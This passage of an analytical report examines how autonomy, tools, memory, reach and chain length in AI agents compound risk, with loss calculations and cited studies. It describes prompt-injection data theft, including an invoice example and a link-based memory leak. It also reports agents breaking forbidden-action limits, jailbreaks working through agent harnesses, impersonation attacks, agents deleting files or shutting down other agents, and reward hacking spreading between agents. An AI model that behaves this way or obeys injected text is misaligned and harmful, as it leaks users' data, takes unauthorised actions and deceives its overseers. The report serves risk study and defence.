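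Experts also got longer chains than novices, at about 12 actions per prompt compared with five, a gap of 140%. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up its five-point expertise scale added only 9%, which compounds to about 41% from novice to expert. Much of the raw gap therefore seems to reflect what experts work on and which models they use.

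Shared standards make tools easier to add. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 products supported the Model Context Protocol (MCP), including 12 of the 13 enterprise platforms. But enterprise agents tended to have the most constrained set of actions, so a product can connect to many tools without having much reach.

Growing trust affects autonomy most directly. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often, and Anthropic staff told Willison in 2026 that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. This probably lengthens chains, since the agent stops less often for approval. People who trust an agent more might also connect more accounts to it, but the approval data don't show whether they do.

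Agents can supply some of the missing features themselves. AI coding tools now help to build most new public MCP servers, which increases the number of tools any agent could use. The features would be more closely linked if an agent wrote a tool, installed it and kept it for later sessions, because it would then be using its autonomy to gain both tools and memory. Stein's data cover only public servers, so they don't show how often agents do this.

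### Do tool AIs become agents?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that predates today's language-model agents, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that AI systems wouldn't remain tools for long, mainly because of competition between firms. A "tool AI" only provides information for a person to act on, as Google Maps suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Holden Karnofsky had suggested that advanced AI could be extremely useful in this form and much safer than an agent.

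Part of the argument is that human checks slow software down. If a check takes up half the time of every trading decision, making the software infinitely fast would only double the speed of the whole process, so the better the software gets, the more a firm gains by removing the person. People can also start to introduce errors as software improves. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a program, the humans at first improved on the program's choices. By around 2007, Gwern writes, victories increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit.

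Gwern also argues that a system that can act will become more intelligent than one that can't, because it can choose which data to collect, how long to work on a problem, and when to consult a long-term memory, a database or the internet. An agent can also refrain from acting, so Gwern argues that in principle it should always do at least as well as a tool AI, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

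If this is right, autonomy, tools and memory should grow together, because a system that can act benefits more from each. The histories of some products are consistent with this. ChatGPT and Perplexity both launched in 2022 and gained agentic features later, and 24 of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index launched or received major agentic updates in 2024 or 2025. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that AI companies are making their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

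The economic argument is stronger for trading and chess than for many other tasks. A clerk who spends a minute checking a $5,000 payment slows the wholesaler's agent a lot, but the wholesaler loses little by paying suppliers an hour later. The claim about intelligence only partly fits recent history, since language models gained much of their ability by learning to predict existing text, before developers gave them tools. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects "the pressure will always be there."

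### Reasons they may come apart

Developers and users can withhold permissions from an agent no matter how capable the model is, and developers have reasons to do so. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who build agent products, 8 of 35 participants raised the risk that agents would violate policies, and 10 mentioned new ways for attackers to access the systems around the agent.

Narrow agents also sell. Stein cites a survey of 306 people implementing agents, which found that current deployments focus on tasks with few steps. This makes commercial sense because a wholesaler that needs help with invoices gains little from an agent that can also book flights.

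Anthropic suggests that trust in agents could grow more slowly in fields such as law, medicine and finance than in software engineering, because people can test code by running it, whereas checking an agent's work in those other fields may take significant effort. Software engineering was the only field that accounted for more than a few percent of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample.

Some lawyers do use agents, though. Between October 2025 and April 2026, management, sales and legal occupations were the fastest-growing groups of Claude Code users outside software. Anthropic gives the example of a lawyer who builds a script to flag missing clauses in a folder of contracts. A law firm could use agents for a lot of this kind of work before it let one send advice to a client.

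AlphaGo and Waymo's cars have very uneven agentic profiles, which shows that systems with such profiles can be useful. But neither is a language-model agent, so they don't show how common uneven profiles are among today's agents.

Developers may also deliberately avoid combining some features in the same agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless a system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are limited and it is robustly aligned, meaning it reliably does what people intend. A developer who followed this advice would give the most autonomy to the agents with the least reach. Autonomy and reach could then both rise on average while remaining negatively correlated across agents.

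### Risk and autonomy in Anthropic's tool calls

Anthropic's February 2026 study is the most direct test of whether autonomy and high stakes occur together. Claude rated 998,481 tool calls from the public API for risk and autonomy, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Anthropic then grouped similar calls, averaged the scores within each group, and described the high-risk, high-autonomy area as "sparsely populated but not empty".

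| Group of similar tool calls | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hide code that steals access keys in ordinary-looking software | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Move metallic sodium and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieve patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploy fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trade cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Send meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
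| Run routine checks on a system's health | 1.1 | 8.0 |

These examples come from the extremes, but they suggest that people often give agents less autonomy when the risk is higher. Agents check systems and send reminders mostly on their own, while they handle medical records and dangerous chemicals under closer instruction. The clearest exception is the theft of access keys, though Anthropic believes that many such calls were security tests. The scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any one of them. Cryptocurrency trading, for instance, has an average risk score of only 2.2, but it could still lose someone's savings.

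Averaging can hide dangerous combinations. If half the calls in a group scored 9 on both scales and half scored 1, the group would appear at 5 on both, in the middle of the chart. Anthropic also excluded groups with too few calls or customers, so an unusual and risky use by a handful of firms wouldn't appear. Security tests cause the opposite error by making some real use look riskier than it is. It isn't clear which error is larger.

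The same study gives better evidence that autonomy rises with task complexity. On the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, 87% of tool calls appeared to have some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds.

Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom. Either explanation would link autonomy to chain length, though complexity is only a rough proxy for the number of steps, and the API data don't include whole chains.

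The figures on irreversible actions have the same problem as the five averages. About 0.8% of the calls, or roughly 8,000, looked irreversible, and around 27% of all calls had no apparent human involvement. If irreversibility and human involvement were independent, about 2,200 calls would have been both irreversible and unsupervised. But the two percentages are compatible with any number from zero, if people supervised every irreversible call, to about 8,000, if they supervised none of them.

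The data also date from late 2025 and early 2026, before Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users. Anthropic expected agents at the extremes of risk and autonomy to become more common as use spread beyond software, but a single sample can't test that forecast.

### Thirty products compared

The AI Agent Index covers products from many developers. Staufer and colleagues used public documents and correspondence with the developers to record 45 fields of information about each product, including its tools, memory and autonomy. They didn't test the agents.

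Chat products generally operated at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. Enterprise platforms operated at level 1 or 2 while a customer designed an agent, but the finished agent often ran at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an event such as a new email. Four products show how differently the features can combine.

| Product | Autonomy | What it can act on | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
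| ChatGPT Agent | Levels 2 to 4 | Websites and a hosted virtual computer | Asks before sensitive steps such as checkout; limited network access from its terminal |
| Perplexity Comet | Levels 4 to 5 | Websites, through the browser | Defences against prompt injection; no documented sandbox |
| HubSpot Breeze | Levels 1 to 3 in design, 5 when triggered automatically | A company's databases, customer records and internal tools | Tool permissions and user roles |
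| Claude Code | Levels 1 to 4 | Files, shell commands and MCP tools | Asked before edits and commands by default at the time |

Comet combined high autonomy with broad access to the web, and a user who had sent it a request could not easily intervene before it finished. Breeze could run with less human involvement, since an event could start it, but it mostly worked within the company's own systems. ChatGPT Agent had broad reach but stopped for approval where a mistake would do the most harm. A ranking by autonomy alone would put Comet and Breeze close together, although a malicious website is a much more obvious threat to Comet.

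The Index can't show how strongly the features are linked across agents in general, because Staufer and colleagues selected products for several of them at once. A product had to reach at least level 2 autonomy, make three or more tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer and handle a range of tasks. They kept 30 of 95 candidates. These criteria excluded products that were high on one feature but very low on another.

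The AI Agent Index also provides little evidence about growth. Its website states that autonomy levels are "rising in parallel" with the number of releases, but the Index describes products at a single date and doesn't track them over time. The 2024 edition used substantially different criteria, so comparing the two editions wouldn't give a reliable trend either. The claim may well be true, since several highly autonomous browser agents were new in 2025.

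### How much is measured and how much is inferred

Of the ten pairs of features, autonomy and chain length have the best evidence for a link. That evidence comes from Claude Code sessions and the public API, and it mostly shows that the two vary together at a given time. Tool access and environmental reach are linked partly by definition. Autonomy and reach may be negatively linked across tasks, as Anthropic's table suggests.

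Four of the ten pairs involve persistent memory, and for those the evidence is mostly descriptive. Jin and colleagues describe OpenClaw as an agent that combines planning, tools and memory stored between sessions. This shows that a single product can have all three, but not that agents with more memory generally get more autonomy or reach. That relationship is harder to test when researchers define an agent by several features at once. Under Bent's definition, for example, every agent has some form of memory.

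Claude Code is the closest to a documented case of the features growing together in one product. By the end of 2025, it had memory files, MCP tools and shell access. Its longest turns nearly doubled in about three months, and auto mode later became the default. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying it and running data pipelines, rose from 14% to 21%. This increase is a reasonable sign of growing reach, because deployed software can affect other people immediately.

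So at least three of the features grew in the same product within about a year. The product also had memory and tool access, but the published figures don't show how much their use grew, or whether the sessions with the longest chains also had the most reach. Joint growth of all five is therefore an inference from the separate trends and their plausible common causes. The inference is fairly strong for coding agents, whose users can test the results and already grant broad permissions, but much weaker for agents that pay invoices or handle medical records.

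## Why might the combination be riskier than the parts?

Together, an agent's features can add more risk than the sum of their separate effects. The expected loss from mistakes is the number the agent makes, multiplied by the share that get past the checks and the average cost of each one that does. In an illustrative calculation for the wholesaler's paying agent, doubling all five features raises the expected loss 32-fold, whereas adding up the five separate increases gives only a sixfold rise. Better models make fewer mistakes, which could cancel this growth, but there is no good evidence yet on which is changing faster.

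### Adding, multiplying and needing everything at once

Epidemiologists have long studied the same problem: whether two risk factors together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose one habit doubles the risk of death and another triples it. A person with both habits has four times the baseline risk if the effects add (1 + 1 + 2) and six times if they multiply (2 × 3). *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (Katsoulis, Gomes and Bamia, 2020) shows that when harmful effects multiply, the combined effect is always greater than the sum.

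Data on 15,903 Greek women illustrate why testing factors in pairs may not be enough. When women had only two of smoking, obesity and a poor diet, the two seemed to do less harm together than the sum of their separate effects. But women with all three had about 3.5 times the death rate of women with none, compared with 2.3 times if the separate effects had added. The estimates are uncertain, and the data are compatible with no excess over that sum.

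Some outcomes occur only if every cause is present. *The causal pie model* (Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch, 2014) gives the example of an electric light, which needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a grid and a power source. If any one is missing, the light stays off, so it makes little sense to ask which matters most. One cause can still look like the main one if the others hardly vary. If nearly all agents had the same tools and autonomy but differed in reach, reach would appear to be the main determinant of risk, as one researcher cited by Mohanty believes it is.

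In practice, people who score agents sometimes add where they mean to multiply. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes software security guidance, calls agentic capabilities "force multipliers", but its 2026 scoring system adds them up. It starts with a flaw's ordinary severity score B, from 0 to 10, and by default raises it by

(10 − B) × (F / 10) × 0.97

OWASP's scoring system uses the sum of ten factors, including autonomy, tools and memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. For a flaw with a severity of 5, long-term memory adds about half a point whether the agent can pay suppliers or only read their invoices. OWASP warns that the scores only rank flaws. The system may be good enough for deciding what to fix first, but it can't be used to estimate how much larger the losses become when capabilities are combined.

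### A loss calculation for the invoice agent

The table gives illustrative values for the paying agent's five features and its model's reliability, with one number for each.

| Number | What it represents | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per task | Chain length | 20 |
| Chance of a harmful mistake per step | Reliability of the model | 0.001 |
| Share of steps that change something | Tool access | 0.25 |
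| Share of mistakes that nobody catches | Autonomy | 0.1 |
| Loss per mistake | Environmental reach | $1,000 |
| Tasks affected through memory | Persistent memory | 1 |

Multiplying the six numbers gives an expected loss of $0.50 per invoice, or $150 a month for 300 invoices. Doubling any one feature raises the loss to $1, an increase of $0.50. Adding the five separate increases to the original $0.50 gives $3 per invoice for an agent with all five features doubled, but the expected loss is actually $16.

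| Features doubled | Expected loss | Prediction from adding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 1 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | $2 | $1.50 |
| 3 | $4 | $2 |
| 4 | $8 | $2.50 |
| 5 | $16 | $3 |

The gap is small for two features but large for five. Testing pairs would narrow it, since each of the ten pairs adds $0.50 beyond the separate effects of its two features. But an auditor who had tested every feature and every pair would still predict a loss of only $8, half the true loss.

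Some of the numbers have upper limits. The share of steps that change something can only quadruple before it reaches 100%, and the share of mistakes that nobody catches can only rise tenfold. The loss per mistake could grow until it equaled the balance of the firm's bank account.

Some of the experts Mohanty interviewed think about risk similarly. One described an expanded set of risks, multiplied by chains of actions and compounded by interactions between agents.

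The multiplication itself is hard to dispute, because the average loss is the average number of mistakes that get through times the average loss from each. Multiplying by the number of steps is correct here because the formula counts mistakes, but it would be wrong for calculating the chance of at least one failure. The assumption that doubling one number leaves the others unchanged is doubtful.

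### The lethal trifecta

Data theft by prompt injection requires three conditions at once, according to Willison (2025) in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. Each can be tolerable alone, but an attacker can use an agent with all three to steal data.

The attack works because a model receives its instructions and everything it reads as one sequence of text, and can't reliably distinguish which parts came from its user. Suppose a fraudster sends the wholesaler an invoice with hidden instructions to send back every supplier's prices. The paying agent can look up the prices in the supplier database and email them to the fraudster. The agent would have no prices to leak without the database, the fraudster couldn't reach it if it didn't read outside documents, and the prices would stay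 inside the firm if it had no email or browser.

The drafting agent can't leak the prices because it can only write drafts in the accounting system. The hidden text could still get it to prepare a payment to the wrong account, so removing one ingredient prevents data theft but not every kind of prompt injection.

A user can easily assemble the trifecta by accident. GitHub's official MCP server provided all three parts by itself, since it could read public comments from strangers, open private code and publish changes. A tool for reading web pages can also send information, because the address it requests can contain data. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul had tricked Claude's chat app into revealing a user's name, home city and employer by following a series of links that spelled them out one letter at a time. The private data came from Claude's memory of past conversations.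 Anthropic has since fixed the vulnerability.

If a firm adds these capabilities one at a time, the first two may seem harmless. Wensink and colleagues describe something similar in genetics, where several mutations can appear neutral until one more completes the set that changes the organism. A safety test of the new tool on its own would also miss the danger, because a tool such as email is harmless in an agent that only reads weather forecasts.

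Removing an ingredient sets one of the numbers in the loss calculation to zero, which makes the whole product zero. A filter only makes that number smaller, and an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 300 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Willison therefore considers even 99% protection a failing grade, and holds that the only reliable defence is to remove one ingredient.

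Recent tests offer some evidence against this view. In July 2026, a company commissioned by Anthropic tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against Claude's latest models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Even without auto mode, only 0.09% succeeded on average. But the testers had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, and even with no successes in 72 scenarios, the newer models could still be vulnerable to about 4% of similar scenarios. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger later found a related attack, which he says works 80% of the time, and that in a few runs auto mode blocked Claude's own attempt to stop the harmful program.

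### Do better models cancel the growth?

If all five features doubled but the paying agent's mistake rate fell from one in 1,000 steps to one in 32,000, the expected loss would stay at $0.50.

There is decent evidence that newer models make fewer harmful mistakes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. In simulated airline customer service, the newest models broke rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation across all the models was a wrong charge or refund, which would also cost the wholesaler most directly.

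OpenAI similarly reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls. But in OpenAI's earlier simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions slightly more often than GPT-5.5.

None of this evidence shows a fall close to 32-fold. The airline test had only 26 tasks, and a language model judged the violations. Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents had become only slightly more consistent and often failed when they repeated a task they could solve. Inconsistency doesn't in itself raise the average loss, but it makes trial runs less informative, because an agent that handles an invoice correctly in a trial may get the same invoice wrong the next day.

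People may also cancel out the improvement by giving agents longer tasks. Suppose the mistake rate halves and the wholesaler responds by extending the chain from 20 steps to 40. The expected number of mistakes per invoice stays at 0.02, so the improvement has offset only the longer chain. If the other four features also double, the expected loss rises 16-fold, to $8.

### Self-correction and benefits

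A longer chain isn't always riskier, because the agent can use the extra steps to check its work. Suppose the paying agent adds 20 steps that only read, such as comparing an account number with the one on the supplier's last invoice. This doubles the number of steps but halves the share that change something, so the expected loss stays at $0.50. If the checks catch half the mistakes that would otherwise get through, the expected loss falls to $0.25. This calculation somewhat understates the loss, since a misreading in one of the extra steps could still cause an error in a later payment.

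Memory can help in the same way. An agent that has stored a supplier's confirmed account number can notice when a fraudster sends a different one. But false entries can affect many later tasks, so the net effect depends on how accurate the agent's memory is and how quickly someone corrects the errors.

Developers' experience suggests that agents don't yet correct themselves well enough. In *The Perils of Agency*, 19 of 35 participants described how agents worsen the problem of inaccurate models, because errors compound over long autonomous runs. These are opinions, and the study didn't measure how often agents repair their own errors.

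The benefits of agents also grow. Anthropic reports that at its business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though the most productive users may have adopted it first.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risks to people grow with the control they give up, and that developers should not build systems that can write and run their own code beyond preset limits. It distinguishes cases where more autonomy brings both benefits and risks, such as help with everyday tasks, from cases where it amplifies existing risks, such as inaccuracy. The evidence, drawn from research literature and product descriptions, supports the paper's account of how harm could arise but doesn't show whether the risks grow faster than the benefits.

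For routine work, the maximum benefit is usually smaller than the maximum loss. If a clerk costs the wholesaler $5 per invoice, an agent that takes over the whole job can save at most $5 per invoice. That saving justifies an expected loss of $0.50, but not one of $16. The maximum benefit could be much larger for work that the firm couldn't previously afford to do.

### When failures coincide

The share of mistakes that nobody catches often depends on several checks. If two checks each miss 10% of mistakes, 1% get past both when the checks fail independently, but 10% get past both when they miss the same mistakes.

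Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers provides a rough test of whether human and automatic checks fail independently. The automatic classifier missed 116 dangerous commands. If people had caught these at the same rate as the others, they would have stopped about 16, but they stopped only 6. So the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to catch. This made little difference in the experiment because people caught few commands anyway, but it would matter more if both checks were good.

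A longer chain can also weaken a check. The testers missed dangerous commands more often as their sessions got longer, while the classifier's performance stayed the same. If the wholesaler relied on a clerk's approvals, a longer chain could therefore raise both the number of mistakes and the share the clerk missed.

Failures can also coincide across agents. Stein points out that many agents run on the same underlying models, so one bad update could cause failures in all of them. This doesn't have to change the average loss, but it makes extreme losses more likely. With all five features doubled, the wholesaler's average loss is $4,800 a month. It could lose roughly that amount every month, or lose nothing for ten years and then $600,000 in one month because a single fault cost it $2,000 on each of 300 invoices. The firm could budget for a steady monthly loss but might not survive losing $600,000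 at once.

Averages are a poor guide to losses that can bankrupt a firm, because a bankrupt firm can't earn the money back later. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. If they included it, an agent that behaved safely 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could still score well.

Even a simple slip can do irreversible damage when protections are missing. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in a handful of cases. While trying to set up a temporary folder, the model wiped the user's home folder by mistake. It could do so because the users had given it full access and ran it without a sandbox.

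### What decides whether total risk rises

Any estimate of everyday losses depends mainly on how quickly the rate of harmful mistakes is assumed to fall compared with the combined growth of the five features. Even if all five grow modestly, that rate must fall a lot to keep losses from rising. The table assumes that all five grow at the same rate and that their effects multiply.

| Yearly growth of each feature | Combined growth | Fall in mistake rate needed to cancel it |
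|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5-fold | 60% |
| 50% | 7.6-fold | 87% |
| 100% | 32-fold | 97% |

No published data give all these rates for the same agents, so it isn't clear whether the expected loss is rising or falling. It could well be falling for some coding agents, whose mistakes are often easy to find and undo, and rising for agents that have recently gained access to money.

Risk also depends heavily on which tasks people leave unchecked. Suppose a mistake costs $1,900 on half of the wholesaler's invoices and $100 on the other half, so the average is still $1,000. If 2% of mistakes get through on the large invoices and 18% on the small ones, the average share is still 10%, but the expected loss falls from $0.50 to $0.14. If the clerk instead checks the small invoices more carefully and the percentages are reversed, the expected loss rises to $0.86. The averages are the same in both cases,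 so a regulator who tracked only averages would miss a sixfold difference in risk.

Anthropic's data on tool calls suggest that people tend to supervise riskier actions more closely. If they keep doing so and models improve quickly, everyday losses could fall even while all five features grow. Data theft is different because an attacker can choose the most vulnerable agent and may need to succeed only once. That risk depends more on how many agents combine all three parts of the trifecta and whether their defences withstand attacks designed to beat them.

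## What do experiments and accidents show about combined features?

In a few experiments, two features together caused far more harmful behaviour than the sum of their separate effects. In the clearest case, the agent had lost track of its limits during a long task and had a tool it could use to break them. But most experiments vary only one or two things at once, and several used old models. Accidents can't supply the missing evidence, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing went wrong.

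### The same model as a chatbot and as an agent

In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o ten harmful requests, three times each. As a chatbot, it refused all 30. As a web agent working on imitations of sites such as Gmail and LinkedIn, it clearly refused only 16 and completed 10. To find out why, the researchers added the agent's components to the chatbot step by step. One change was to put the user's goal in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives from its developer.

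| Setup | Runs without a clear refusal, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0 |
| Chatbot that plans actions step by step | 0 |
| Chatbot with the goal in its system prompt | 2 |
| Both changes | 8 |
| Both changes, plus a browser and a running record of actions and pages | 14 |

If the separate effects of the two changes simply added up, making both would produce 2 runs, but it produced 8. The six extra runs could have come from as few as two of the ten requests, so this is weak evidence of an interaction. One of the two changes also isn't among the five features, because a developer can move the goal out of the system prompt without taking anything away from the agent.

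On real websites, the agent clearly refused in only 3 of 30 runs, but it completed just one harmful task because it struggled with complicated pages. Agents have since become much better at using browsers, so this limitation probably prevents less harm now.

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) makes a similar comparison with newer models. Lee, Sriram and Erichson sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first alone and then inside five harnesses built for scientific work. They counted a request as successful if at least one of three attempts got a harmful answer. With plain requests, the harness DrugAgent raised the success rate by 70 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 46 for GPT-5.5, 18 for GPT-5.6 Luna and none for GPT-6 Luna. Another harness, STELLA, didn't raise it for any of the four.

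Better models may therefore remove much of the effect when people ask directly. But when an attacking program kept rewording each request in response to the model's answers, it succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-6 Luna alone and on 8% to 30% when the model ran inside a harness. A harness changes the instructions, context, tools and number of steps together, and Lee and colleagues don't know which of these mattered. They had GPT-5.5 judge the answers, so some of the "harmful" chemistry may not have worked.

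*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) isolates the effect of tool access in a setting close to the wholesaler's. Two open models had access to a simulated bank whose rules banned transfers over $1,000 and splitting payments to get around that limit. Llama 3.1 broke the rules in 63% of plain requests and 85% of ambiguous ones, such as those that described a transfer as an internal adjustment. Mistral 7B never broke them in plain requests but did in 76% of ambiguous ones.

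Without the tools, Llama 3.1 never recommended breaking the rules. The comparison exaggerates the effect of tools, because a model without them can't make a forbidden transfer. But it does show that a model can state a rule correctly in conversation and break it when it acts. In one example, the chatbot refused to move $2,000, while the agent sent $1,000 twice. The wholesaler's transfer tool rejects payments over $5,000, but an agent could split a larger payment in the same way unless the tool also checked the total.

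Both models are several years old, and newer ones might follow such rules more reliably. But *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) points to a related problem in simulations with a wide range of mainstream models. Agents often chose tools with more privileges than the task required, or switched to them after a weaker tool failed temporarily.

### A long task and a forbidden action

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, designed their experiment to test for interactions. They gave five models ordinary office and computing jobs that they could always finish by permitted means. In half of the runs, the harness replaced the agent's history with a summary that kept the goal but omitted the limits on the agent's actions. In half of the runs, a forbidden action became available partway through. Each cell below shows how often agents broke the limits in 300 runs.

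| | Limits visible | Limits missing |
|---|---|---|
| No forbidden action available | 0% | 0% |
| Forbidden action available | 9% | 55% |

Adding the separate effects predicts 9% for the last cell, about a sixth of the actual rate. However, the two zeros were certain in advance, since an agent can't take an action without a tool for it. The informative result is in the bottom row, where removing the limits raised the violation rate from 9% to 55%.

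In one job, an agent had to prepare to restore an earlier version of a failing service, then wait for the release owner's approval. The summary included the failing service and the available earlier version but not the need for approval. All 25 agents that worked from such a summary restored the earlier version without asking.

Across ten new kinds of job, when the limits were missing, agents broke them in 62% of runs, with rates from 30% to 92% depending on the model. When the researchers restored only the limits, there were no violations in 250 runs. Shortening the history did not itself cause violations. In the four jobs where Ying and colleagues checked this, summaries that kept the limits led to no violations, compared with a rate of 87% for summaries that left them out. Urgency mattered less, raising the violation rate from 49% to 61% in the most dangerous condition.

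This is good evidence that long tasks and powerful tools can be much riskier together if the agent loses track of its limits along the way. It doesn't show how often that happens, because the researchers wrote the summaries to omit the limits. An agent that can't see a limit isn't disobeying it, and a person given the same summary might well have made the same mistake.

Two other studies suggest the problem arises without deliberate omissions. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 broke a safety limit set many turns earlier in 11.5% of cases, although nobody was trying to mislead it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) analysed more than 3,100 runs in four domains and found that planning and memory failures, such as forgetting earlier information, became dominant as tasks got longer. Longer chains therefore seem to change the kind of mistakes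 agents make as well as the number.

Features don't always compound, though. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested how all 32 combinations of planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-review affected performance, not safety. On questions that required several facts, a small Llama model scored 0.233 out of 1 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored almost the same with one component as with five.

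For the small model, adding up the five separate effects explained about 92% of the variation between combinations. Adding interactions between pairs made the formula's predictions worse for combinations not used to fit it. This is a reason to doubt that every pair of features interacts strongly. But the questions took at most four steps and the memory lasted for only one task, so Liu tested much shorter chains and much more limited memory than a deployed agent has. None of these experiments tested all 32 combinations of the five features for safety.

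### Two weeks with live agents

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied six OpenClaw agents in a realistic setting rather than a controlled experiment. Four agents ran on the open model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, files that served as memory, and access to the chat platform Discord. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used them and tried to make them fail.

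The study describes eleven problem cases. The second column below is an inference from the descriptions, because the researchers didn't remove features to see which failures would disappear.

| What happened | Features it needed |
|---|---|
| An agent refused to give a stranger a Social Security number, then forwarded the whole email that contained it | Tool access, autonomy |
| An agent disabled its own email program to protect a stranger's secret | Tool access, autonomy, environmental reach |
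| Two agents exchanged messages for at least nine days after a stranger told them to keep replying to each other | Autonomy, chain length |
| A stranger who used the owner's display name got an agent to delete its memory and instruction files | Tool access, autonomy, environmental reach |
| An agent tried to shut down other agents and removed people from a chat server, on instructions from an outside document | Tool access, autonomy, environmental reach, persistent memory |

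The last case shows most clearly how features can combine. A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to save a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. Ash followed the new rules and, without being asked, shared the link with another agent. Because Ash had memory, the researcher didn't have to plant the instructions again in each session, and because it had tools, the rules could lead to actions as well as text.

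In two cases, a missing ability made things worse. Ash disabled its email program because it had no tool for deleting a single message, but the message remained on the email provider's server. The impersonator first used the owner's name in a channel where Ash had already seen the owner's real account, and Ash noticed the mismatch. The same trick worked in a new private channel, where Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation. A narrow deletion tool and a better shared memory might have prevented these failures, so removing features isn't always safer.

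"Autonomy" in the table means that no owner approved the action. The agents rarely started work without a person prompting them, even when their owners told them to act independently, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. A more reliable version of the software could therefore be more useful and do more damage before anyone noticed.

The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused more than 14 variations on a request that used fake administrator commands. Others refused to forge an email's sender or to edit stored emails directly. An agent called Doug warned another agent, Mira, that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests to both of them, and Mira agreed to stop complying.

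Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen and did not try to estimate how often they do. Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, and the team didn't record every failed attempt. Twenty specialists looking for weaknesses will find more than ordinary users would, though a publicly reachable agent may also attract determined attackers.

### Agents that share a workplace

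Mira became more careful after reading another agent's messages, but bad behaviour can spread in the same way. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems that contained a faulty test, which correct code always failed. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, while a cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code that recognised the test and returned the answer needed to pass.

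Among agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated when they could read a file of teammates' submissions and saw that the system had accepted a cheat. Other OpenAI models reacted less strongly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Catching a cheat didn't stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the file also cheated. Early warnings worked better. When one teammate had cheated and the system hadn't labelled the cheat as accepted, 61 of 80 agents copied it. One warning from an honest agent reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

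Vaid also provides some evidence on memory. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could easily be chance. The cheating seems to have carried over mainly through the full conversation. Starting a new session for each task might therefore limit the spread, as long as the new agents can't read the old submissions.

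Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the high rates measure how cheating spreads once it has begun. Cheating also depends heavily on the type of task. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds, but on a second problem none of 3,055 agents cheated.

Teams can also do worse when no agent cheats. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one Claude agent with a team of nine running on the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost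 at least $1,445 per patient.

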